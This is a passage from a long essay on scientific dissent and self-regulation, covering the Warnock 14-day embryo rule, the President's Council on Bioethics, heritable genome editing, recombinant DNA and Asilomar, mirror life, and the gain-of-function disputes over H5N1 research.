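Biology did not dictate the 14-day limit on embryo research. Warnock had privately told her officials that she had no objection to experiments at any stage, but she accepted that public feeling required a limit. She wanted it set in days, which anyone could count, because scientists could dispute a stage of development. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, later said the limit "isn't really a justifiable position intellectually". The geneticist David Galton thought it ridiculous to criminalize studying a sixteen-day embryo. Warnock replied that a 30 mph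 speed limit is also arbitrary.

*The Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology*, a summary held by Arizona State University, describes three dissents at the end of the 1984 report. Marshall and two social workers, Madeline Carriline and Jean Walker, opposed all experiments on human embryos. Scott Baker, Anthony Dyson, N. Edwards and Wendy Greengross accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. Greengross also joined David Davies in arguing that the new regulator should license surrogacy, whereas the majority wanted to prosecute professionals who arranged it. Eight of the sixteen members signed at least one dissent, and seven opposed creating embryos for research.

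That October a minister told the House of Lords that the government had set aside time for public debate because the members were divided over research and surrogacy (Hansard (1984)). Parliament took six years to pass a law, which adopted the fourteen-day limit and allowed scientists to create embryos for research under licence, so both groups of dissenters on embryos lost. The two members who dissented on surrogacy did better. Within months Warnock began to think they were right and blamed herself for bulldozing the majority, and British law came to permit surrogacy without commercial agencies.

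Marshall's objection was a purpose challenge, so no limit on the number of days could have met it. The 14-day limit reassured people who were uneasy about research without being wholly opposed. At first it barely restricted scientists, because for over thirty years nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. When researchers reached thirteen days, Warnock still thought it too soon to extend the limit, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 Day Rule*. In late 2024, the regulator her committee had proposed recommended extending it to 28 days. The Parliamentary and Scientific Committee's *PSC Disc Meeting 18th May 2026* (2026) records that the law professor Sarah Devaney listed the rule among the current challenges for regulation.

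### The President's Council on Bioethics

President George W. Bush set up a council of eighteen members in 2001 under Leon Kass, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago. Its first report, in July 2002, dealt with cloning. The members all opposed cloning to produce children, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for research, which destroys them. Ten recommended a four-year moratorium, and seven wanted to allow the research under regulation. The remaining member, who had missed most of the meetings, took no position.

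The majority was less united than the vote suggests. Walen (2002), in *Cloning for Research and Therapy, Not to Produce Children*, points out that seven of the ten ultimately wanted a permanent ban. The moratorium was therefore the first choice of only three members. The council chose to print both recommendations rather than present a "spurious consensus", a phrase quoted in PBS NewsHour's *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (2002), and it included members' personal statements in an appendix. Bush had wanted a permanent ban, which neither recommendation gave him. Congress enacted neither the ban nor the moratorium.

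On 27 February 2004 the White House dropped two members who had sided with the research, the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May. A spokeswoman said their terms had expired in January but, when asked, conceded that every member's had. Corpus Callosum's *Strange Way To Run An Ethics Board* (2004) reproduces the Washington Post report of this exchange. Kass offered a better reason, writing that the council was turning from reproduction and genetics to neuroscience and so had less need of a cell biologist. He also hinted at Blackburn's poor attendance, and Slate confirmed that she had missed about half the meetings. Kass called any link between her removal and her opinions "simply false".

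*A Bush Bioethics Brawl* (Zorich, 2004) reported Blackburn's claim that she had lost her place for speaking out in favour of cloning for research and against limits on federal funding of stem cell work. According to Slate, the likely cause was her emails to Kass objecting to drafts that she believed misrepresented the science. The following week, she and Janet Rowley, who kept her seat on the council, published a critique of its reports. Slate observed that this helped both sides, because Kass had not removed every critic but Blackburn was evidently not the only dissatisfied member. May's case is less clear, because he said in a statement that he had never really planned to serve more than two years, but also told a reporter that leaving had not been his choice.

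Slate judged that all three new members, one of whom filled an older vacancy, leaned against cloning for research. Diana Schaub had written that "cloning is an evil". Peter Lawler said he did not oppose cloning for research, which Slate found hard to reconcile with his views on abortion. If Slate read all three correctly and nobody else changed their mind, the council's division of 10 to 7 would have become 13 to 5. Kass told Zorich that the council was "diverse by design", and it still included supporters of the research. Even so, the change in balance makes it hard to believe that Blackburn's views played no part in her removal.

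President Barack Obama ended the council in June 2009, a few months before its charter expired. His spokesman called it a philosophically inclined group that had favoured discussion over consensus, and said Obama wanted practical policy options. Ten council members had publicly criticised his stem cell policy that March. Obama's own commission lasted until he left office in January 2017, and Donald Trump did not replace it during his first term.

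### What critics gain and what they pay

Appointed or grant-funded critics can spend years on a question that a laboratory technician could raise only in a letter. They can read drafts, question scientists and put their reasoning on the public record. Marshall's objection reached Parliament with the government's report, while Schatz's letter about Tuskegee went into a file. The genome grants also created a profession that hardly existed before 1990, with the knowledge to argue in detail.

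Taking the field's money limits critics, partly by influencing which questions they study. Eric Lander, a leading genome scientist, was asked whether the genome project would distort research in molecular biology. He answered that it was much more likely to distort research in bioethics. Scholars follow grants, so grants for studying consequences steer them towards that subject without any need for censorship. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, refused to seek the programme's money because it wanted to keep its independence.

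The other problem is insecurity, which depends on how the body is designed. Warnock's committee dissolved after it reported, so nobody could punish its dissenters by declining to renew their terms. Andrews and Blackburn sat on standing bodies whose members needed the continuing goodwill of the people they advised. Grantees were safer than either, because most had university posts and the NIH could not easily take back a published book. A temporary body with a broad question and a right to publish dissent therefore looks better suited to challenging a field's purpose than a permanent seat does. But its members are gone when circumstances change, as they have with the fourteen-day rule.

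### Heritable genome editing

Scientists are now arguing about another goal, altering embryos so that the resulting children pass the changes to their descendants. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child was born later. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and found that his team had forged ethics documents.

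Critics of He's conduct objected that the edits were imprecise, that the parents had not understood the risks, and that doctors already had ways to stop the father's HIV from reaching a child. At least one eminent scientist had objected beforehand, though not publicly. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company, learned of the pregnancy by email that April, replied that He was risking the child's health, and asked to be left out of it. In 2021 advisers to the World Health Organization recommended a mechanism for reporting illegal or unsafe editing, which would help with cases like He's but would not settle whether a careful, lawful version of his experiment should go ahead.

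Supporters of the goal point to couples who cannot have a healthy child genetically related to both of them, for instance because both have the same recessive disease. Such couples are very rare. Most others at risk can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Opponents add that future generations cannot consent, that mistakes would be inherited, and that parents would soon feel pressure to pay for enhancements.

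In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies. They included Lander and Emmanuelle Charpentier, a co-inventor of the editing method CRISPR. They suggested a moratorium of about five years, during which laboratory research could continue. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, judged the use justified and had broad agreement in its own society. Under the proposal, society at large would decide whether to pursue such uses, rather than scientists.

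Jennifer Doudna, Charpentier's fellow inventor, argued later that year that moratoria were no longer strong enough and that governments needed enforceable rules. Others had already asked for a "responsible path" towards clinical use. The British and American scientific academies took something like this approach in 2020, when their commission described the safety evidence a first use would need and limited first uses to serious single-gene diseases. No one could yet meet the commission's standards. But a path to clinical use makes the dispute mainly about how the work is done, because people who oppose the goal itself then have to argue about error rates.

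In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international halt to heritable human genome editing. Their members develop treatments that alter a patient's cells without affecting descendants, so a scandal over edited babies could hurt them too. That self-interest does not weaken their argument about safety, and it may explain why an industry group supported halting a related line of work. That October Preventive, an American start-up, announced nearly $30 million in funding to investigate whether heritable editing could be made safe.

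At the start of 2026 there was no binding global moratorium on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though most countries with a policy on the practice prohibit it. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and none that expressly allowed it. In the United States, a clause in the annual spending law has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to do so since December 2015. A House subcommittee dropped the clause in May 2019, and the full committee restored it a few weeks later.

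## Biologists who stopped their own work: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Most of the scientists who called for a halt to heritable editing had no plans to make edited babies. In two other cases, biologists called a halt to work that they or close colleagues were doing or hoped to do. In 1974 molecular biologists postponed some of their experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. They wanted to learn how to do the work safely, and resumed most of it the following year. Fifty years later, 38 scientists argued that nobody should create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life.

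### From a phone call to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the plans at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object that the virus's genes might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

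Some of the early doubts went beyond safety. Berg discussed the new biology over dinner in 1970 with Leon Kass, who later led President Bush's bioethics council, and the two exchanged letters afterwards. On a visit to the NIH in 1971, Berg said some colleagues felt there was a line in manipulating the genome that nobody should cross until scientists knew more.

By the summer of 1973, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a convenient way to splice DNA from different sources. Boyer described it that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal annual meeting. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, Singer and Soll (1973) warned of "new kinds of viruses with biological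 activity of unpredictable nature." They proposed a committee to study the danger to laboratory workers and the public, but did not ask whether anyone should combine the genes of different species.

The academy asked Berg to lead the committee. At its meeting in April 1974, Norton Zinder reportedly said that if the members "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments. That July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in *Science* with eleven signatures. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and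 asked for an NIH advisory committee and an international meeting.

Cohen feared that the committee would single out his field and threatened to write a rival letter, so Berg invited him to sign the committee's letter. His signature probably strengthened the moratorium, since the people asking for it now included those with the most to lose. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, although many protested.

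### What Asilomar left out

About 150 scientists from thirteen countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Berg had chosen them for their expertise. Sixteen journalists came too, on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore opened the meeting and set aside two subjects, biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. That left the question of which experiments were safe enough to do, and with what precautions.

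There were good reasons to narrow the agenda. The participants had less than four days and could barely agree on containment. They had no special authority on war or eugenics, and a 1972 treaty already banned biological weapons. Despite the treaty, the Soviet Union was starting a secret weapons programme that would use the new genetics. The day after the meeting ended, a new NIH committee adopted its conclusions as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, so the scientists' choice of agenda also shaped government policy.

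A dissenter could influence decisions within that agenda. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, had already clashed with James Watson in 1971, when Lewis was reluctant to share potentially hazardous viruses without a safety agreement and Watson listed ways to force him to. At Asilomar, Lewis's working group proposed letting most experiments with animal viruses proceed under existing precautions. Lewis wrote a minority report, which only he signed, asking scientists to wait for carriers of the DNA that could not survive outside the laboratory. A day later the group unanimously endorsed that kind of safeguard. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, had been pressing the same idea on the whole meeting, so Lewis was not solely responsible.

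Critics of the meeting itself had less success. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a left-wing group. The signatories, who included molecular biologists at Harvard and MIT, argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Berg had invited one signatory, the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, who did not attend. The group later complained in its *Gene Implantation* that nearly everyone at Asilomar was a research director.

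On the last morning, the participants agreed overwhelmingly that "the pause is over". Only four or five voted against the final statement, and the best-known of them wanted fewer rules. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to lift the moratorium without such detailed restrictions, and Joshua Lederberg feared that the recommendations would become law. The participants never voted on whether to abandon the research.

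*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched four levels of risk with four levels of containment and deferred the most dangerous experiments. It acknowledged that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems, but left these for the longer term. The NIH guidelines of June 1976 followed a similar plan, with precautions ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers.

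The historian Sheldon Krimsky later criticised how the organisers had chosen participants, limited discussion and handled dissent. He admitted that they might have lost control of a more open meeting. Berg and his colleagues would probably have seen that as a serious drawback, since they needed an agreement that working scientists would keep.

### Chargaff and the radicals

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements of DNA in the 1940s had helped lead to the discovery of the double helix, criticized the goal itself. In a letter to *Science* in June 1976, he asked whether scientists had the right to irreversibly counteract "the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years" to satisfy their ambition and curiosity. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported Cohen's reply that evolutionary wisdom had also produced plague, smallpox and polio.

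Cohen's reply counters the idea that nature knows best, but not the worry about irreversibility. Even if a laboratory stops an experiment, it cannot recall an organism that has already spread. Evidence can help to show whether such an organism would spread, but not whether scientists have the right to make it, and the safety guidelines gave Chargaff no way to pursue that part of his objection.

At seventy, Chargaff risked little by being rude. He had received the National Medal of Science in 1974, though he still thought of himself as "the outsider on the inside" (quoted in Cohen and Lehman, 2010, *Erwin Chargaff*). People earlier in their careers risked more. *Time* reported that junior researchers were keeping quiet for fear of losing tenure or grants, and that a Harvard thesis adviser had disowned a graduate student for joining the debate.

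Science for the People tried to raise the issues that Asilomar had left out. In *Current Opinion* (1976), its Boston group demanded a halt to all work, including military research, that combined genes from organisms not known to exchange them naturally. The group wanted time for democratic decisions and for techniques that did not require new microbes. Distillations recounts that Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had signed the group's letter to Asilomar, warned television viewers about "genetic engineering of people" while sitting next to Berg. By 1977 Berg was telling a senator that the public debate had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

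### Cambridge convenes a jury

The public got a more direct say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments at P3, the second-highest level of containment. The biologists George Wald and Ruth Hubbard opposed the plan and encouraged the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, to intervene. Vellucci, an old enemy of the university, warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein."

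After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5 to 4 in July 1976 for a three-month halt to research that required the two highest levels of containment. Harvard and MIT complied. Science for the People objected that the halt did not cover experiments the NIH considered less dangerous, and that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers for both sides.

The council also asked for a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, chose eight residents, among them a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and two doctors. None had done biological research. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained that he had not filled the board with scientists because the experts disagreed and he doubted he could find any without a settled opinion. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral members, because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying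 to win over the neutrals. The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, working "like a jury", as Cambridge Day puts it.

The city's review did far better than Asilomar on standing, but its scope was no broader. Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. A member who thought that nobody should redesign organisms had to express the objection as a worry about leaks. The board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. Wald remained opposed, and the council extended the halt twice while it deliberated. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci's amendment to ban the work outright failed.

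The City of Cambridge passed its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. The ordinance made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, banned the most hazardous experiments and set a fine of $200 a day. It called for each institution's safety committee to include a technician and an outside member of the community, and required the city to create a way for laboratory staff to report violations. Citizens had turned voluntary scientific rules into law and given junior staff a way to challenge how research was conducted, without questioning its goal.

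### When the rules were relaxed

The NIH did not substantially relax the Asilomar restrictions until the end of 1978. By then, experiments and further analysis had convinced most specialists that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous, and the feared epidemics never occurred.

Supporters of Asilomar conclude that caution worked because a short delay and common rules let scientists learn while they worked, and may have saved the field from harsher laws. Others, including Watson, came to think the moratorium had been a mistake because it frightened the public about imaginary dangers. Fredrickson points out that the meeting should not be judged by the later absence of harm, since nobody there could have known about it.

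Tina Stevens and Stuart Newman of the Alliance for Humane Biotechnology, critics quoted by GMWatch, say Asilomar set a precedent for self-regulation by establishing that scientists would "oversee their own enterprises". Their account gives Cambridge slightly too little credit and overlooks the NIH's power to withdraw money. But that power did not extend to privately funded companies, and Singer (1977) urged that the guidelines apply to them too.

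The safety record answers the question researchers asked at Asilomar and supports the decision to relax the containment rules, but it has no bearing on Signer's warning about what people would do with a technique that worked. Researchers were still arguing about the subject Baltimore had set aside when He Jiankui announced the birth of the edited twins in 2018.

### Why 38 scientists opposed mirror life

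Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Living things mostly use one form of each, with left-handed building blocks for proteins and right-handed ones for DNA. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which may lead to longer-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be built from these mirror molecules throughout. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says it may become possible in 10 to 30 years.

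Some biologists had been trying to create mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was one of them until she studied the risks and "changed track" in 2023, according to a Guardian report quoted by Common Dreams. She became first author on *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a warning published in *Science* in December 2024. Her 37 co-authors included two Nobel laureates, the genome pioneer Craig Venter, and specialists in immunology, ecology and plant disease. A 299-page technical report set out the evidence.

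They argued that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through ecosystems. Much of the world's food would have the wrong handedness for it, but the authors, who had been sceptical at first, concluded that it could probably find enough to live on.

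They recommended against research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders to make clear that they would not pay for it. This challenges the purpose of the research, because better containment would not satisfy the objection. But the objection is conditional, since they invited others to check their findings and said what might change their minds. Chargaff set no such condition when he questioned the right to alter evolution.

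### How much to stop

Few scientists publicly support building a mirror organism. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from John Glass, a synthetic biologist and co-author of the warning, who said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" agreed with that view. Deciding how early in the research to stop is harder. The New York Times (2024) reported a call to ban research that "could lead to" such an organism, which covers far more than research aimed at making one. For example, a laboratory that improves the tools for making mirror drugs might unintentionally bring a mirror cell closer.

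Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that fears about a mirror organism that is still far off should not hold back useful work on molecules. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" argues that its recommendation would have little effect on such work, since chemists can make mirror molecules without living cells. Both positions are reasonable if researchers can identify a late step that is needed to make an organism and for little else. If the molecular work and the organism require the same tools until almost the last step, a narrow ban may come too late, while a broad one would give up medical benefits.

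In February 2025, researchers, funders and policymakers at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. Scientists continued the discussion at conferences in Paris in June and Manchester in September. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, whose advice does not bind governments, recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

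Some signatories of the Asilomar statement wrote in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough", because a determined person would be hard to stop once the technology existed. They wanted lasting policy as well. In July 2026 Ireland still found prevention harder than one might expect, and in November Glickstein described the policy discussions as emerging. The halt therefore seemed to depend mainly on scientists' restraint and funders' willingness to refuse money, rather than on binding law.

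### Why this goal was open to challenge

Senior objectors and cooperative funders helped in both cases. Berg and Watson were as eminent in 1974 as Venter and the Nobel laureates were in 2024, and the NIH made Asilomar's conclusions conditions of its grants. This helps explain why people listened, but not why only the mirror-life scientists asked their colleagues to give up the goal.

The number of people with a stake in the work probably matters more. By 1974 several groups were planning recombinant experiments, and the method was easy to copy. Few laboratories were trying to build a mirror cell, so a handful of researchers could end much of the active work by changing their own plans. They could also turn to other synthetic cells or to mirror molecules, so their careers did not depend on it.

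Mirror life was also much easier to give up because its benefits were more distant and replaceable. Researchers expected discoveries from recombinant DNA almost at once, and Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Human insulin from engineered bacteria was on sale within a decade. Mirror bacteria were of practical interest mainly because they might one day manufacture molecules that chemists could already make in other ways.

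The mirror-life scientists did not have to overcome opposition from employers, and they spoke as a large group of mostly established researchers. Nobody can tell from their experience how the field would have treated a graduate student who raised the same objection alone in 2019. They also acted before companies had invested heavily in building the organism. Critics of research on making viruses more dangerous did not have that advantage once laboratories and grants were in place. If mirror drugs succeed, more laboratories will acquire the relevant skills and more companies will have reasons to resist restrictions, so binding rules are easier to agree on now than they would be later.

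## Gain-of-function virus research: a field divided over its goal

In gain-of-function research, scientists change a virus or another microbe in ways that can make it more harmful, easier to catch or able to infect new species. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives the stated aims as predicting how viruses will evolve, designing vaccines and preparing other countermeasures before an outbreak. Much of this work is uncontroversial. The dispute is about a small number of experiments that could turn a virus unable to cause a pandemic into one that can. Unlike the creation of mirror life, this work was already under way when the dispute became public in 2011.

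### The two bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had by then killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, made altered H5N1 viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

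The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts on research that others might misuse, to review both papers. The experiments were finished, so the board could advise only on how much to publish. In December 2011 it recommended leaving out the details others would need to repeat the work. *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012), a short defence of this advice, explains that the board heard from specialists in influenza and public health and judged that the possible harm outweighed the benefits. The government endorsed the recommendation and sent it to the teams and the journals.

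In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. Their letter defended the work, without doubting its goal, and asked for time to explain its benefits while governments considered what rules it needed. They later extended the pause, which lasted until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The US government issued new rules the following month. Like the biologists at Asilomar, the flu researchers had paused to settle the conditions for continuing their work.

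The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some revision, as CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reported. The teams had supplied more data since December, and Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets infected through the air did not die. Health officials also thought that knowing the mutations would help them spot dangerous strains in nature. The government had found no practical way to give the withheld details only to those who needed them.

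Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. On 12 April he sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government, and copied in the other members. He wrote that the agenda and choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*, published by CIDRAP, the research centre he directs. After somebody leaked the letter to journalists, CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) reported that he had also called a security briefing "incomplete" and "useless".

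Patterson answered on 25 April, quickly compared with the earlier cases, and denied that NIH had wanted a particular result. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports that she thought Osterholm had misunderstood the meeting, because the board's task was to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider its advice on the originals. This was a fair point about the task, but it did not explain why the speakers were, in Osterholm's view, so one-sided. Patterson was also answering a complaint about her own staff's agenda. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, described the board as "an independent expert committee", but NIH arranged the board's meetings and decided when it had work to do.

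Osterholm's letter was a conduct challenge, since he objected to how officials had run a meeting. The larger question of whether NIH should pay anyone to make such viruses was not on the agenda in either review. The board could discuss it informally, but it voted only on two papers.

### July 2014

NIH gave the board little to do for the next two years. Then, in the summer of 2014, government laboratories had several embarrassing accidents. Workers at the CDC may have been exposed to live anthrax, another CDC laboratory had shipped a sample of a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

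On 13 July, NIH told eleven of the board's longest-serving members, about half the board, that their service was over. Osterholm was among them. NIH called the change routine turnover, because the eleven had served since the board's early days and NIH had repeatedly extended their terms. That explanation is plausible, since Osterholm's letter was two years old and those leaving also included Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale, who saw more value in the disputed research than he did. Even so, the board lost Osterholm and most of the members who remembered the 2012 argument just as it was about to start again.

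The next day a group of scientists and other experts, including Osterholm and several other former board members, issued a joint statement. The Cambridge Working Group (2014) said that accidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories. An accident with a newly made, highly transmissible virus could be far worse. The group wanted researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until someone had credibly quantified the risks and benefits and compared the work with safer methods. RT Magazine's *Scientists call for limit on creating dangerous pathogens* also reported this request. The challenge to the research's purpose was conditional, because the assessment might favour the research.

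The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a founder of the group who was then at Harvard, set out its best argument that December with the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby. American records suggested about two accidental infections for every thousand years of work in a high-containment laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by the chance that one infected worker would start an outbreak nobody could contain, which earlier modelling had estimated at 5 to 60 per cent. The result was a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance that a laboratory doing this work would cause a pandemic in any one year. A flu pandemic with such a virus might kill 20 million people or, at worst, more than a billion, so the expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work.

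Fouchier replied that these averages had little to do with his own laboratory. He calculated that, with its precautions, a worker there would catch the virus less than once in 33 billion years. Such a low figure depends on treating the safeguards as though each would fail independently. But the accidents of 2014 happened largely because people did not follow procedures, which can defeat several safeguards at once. Fouchier was probably right that his laboratory was safer than average. Yet even if Lipsitch and Inglesby had overstated the risk a thousandfold, their method would still give an expected toll of 2 to 1,400 deaths a year from one laboratory. Few research programmes have benefits that could justify that, and the people at risk had not agreed to it. Some critics therefore compared the experiments with unethical trials on patients, citing the Nuremberg Code's requirement that an experiment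 produce benefits that researchers could not get in another way.

Within weeks, the other side organised as Scientists for Science and issued a statement saying that researchers could work safely with dangerous pathogens and needed to do so to understand and treat the diseases they cause. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* reported 36 signatories, and Fouchier and Kawaoka were among them. One founder wrote in Boston University's *POV* that the group was convinced that banning certain types of experiments "is not rational".

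Its best argument was that weighing risks against benefits in advance, as the Cambridge group wanted, would probably miss much of the benefit, because the results of basic research are often unexpected and add up over many years. This is true of much of science. Biologists studying how bacteria resist viruses, for example, did not expect to find a tool for editing genes. But the benefits of safer ways of studying flu are just as unpredictable, so the argument gives no special reason to make a virus more transmissible. Uncertainty about the benefits also makes it harder to claim that they outweigh the risks.

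The two groups were partly addressing different questions. CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* pointed out that the second statement never specifically mentioned gain-of-function studies. Its signatories defended work on dangerous pathogens in general, which the Cambridge group had not asked anyone to stop. A few scientists wanted to go further than the Cambridge group. In comments collected in NIH's *Combined Public Comment Nov 2014* (2014), Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins, called for a permanent ban on gain-of-function work with viruses: "Please shut it down and keep it shut down." He favoured more research on flu treatments and surveillance.

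### Three years without funding

On 17 October 2014, the White House suspended new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals, and asked researchers who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause initially stopped 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten, five on influenza and five on MERS, partly because some of the halted work had more to do with vaccines or animal models than with creating pandemic viruses.

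NIH then paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific about $1.1 million for the kind of assessment the Cambridge group had requested. The firm's report, about a thousand pages long, compared altered viruses with the natural strains already in laboratories. It found that most gain-of-function experiments added little risk, but that a few could make a pandemic more likely or more deadly, for example by making a coronavirus more transmissible or helping a flu strain evade existing immunity. Gryphon could not estimate the absolute likelihood of an accident because laboratories kept poor records of human error. It also described the benefits without quantifying them, so nobody could settle the dispute by subtracting the risks from the benefits.

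In May 2016 the advisory board, with its new members, went further and concluded that some studies should not go ahead at all because their benefits could not justify their risks. The critics had won an important point of principle, even though the board had lost several of them as members two years earlier. But the board did not name any forbidden experiments, because it preferred an extra review of each worrying proposal.

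The government adopted that approach when it lifted the pause on 19 December 2017. The Verge Today's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that grants to make viruses more dangerous would go through an additional review. A panel at the health department would ask whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The panel would therefore consider the purpose of the research, which institutional review boards can hardly consider.

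In practice, the panel examined only three projects in roughly its first four years. The agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether to refer it. The panel approved flu work by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's groups in 2018, but the public learned of this from journalists the following year. The panel met in private and did not publish its reasoning. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained that the government was again paying for the experiments without showing why they were worth the danger. Outsiders could not tell whether the panel saw so few proposals because scientists had given up the riskiest work or because NIH interpreted the definition narrowly.

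### A compromise that lasted one day too few

COVID-19 turned a dispute among specialists into a national one. NIH had funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. Some people suspected that the pandemic virus came from a laboratory there, while others thought the evidence pointed to infected animals. Nobody has settled the question. In 2023 the advisory board, then led by the biosecurity specialist Gerald Parker, recommended reviewing a wider range of experiments.

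The Biden administration followed much of this advice in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the new policy would subject more studies to special review but was narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists. Both camps were fairly pleased. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the public would still learn little about the projects under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who had warned against impeding useful research, also welcomed it but thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

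The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump replaced it the day before with an executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. Other experts thought its wording could cover useful, low-risk studies.

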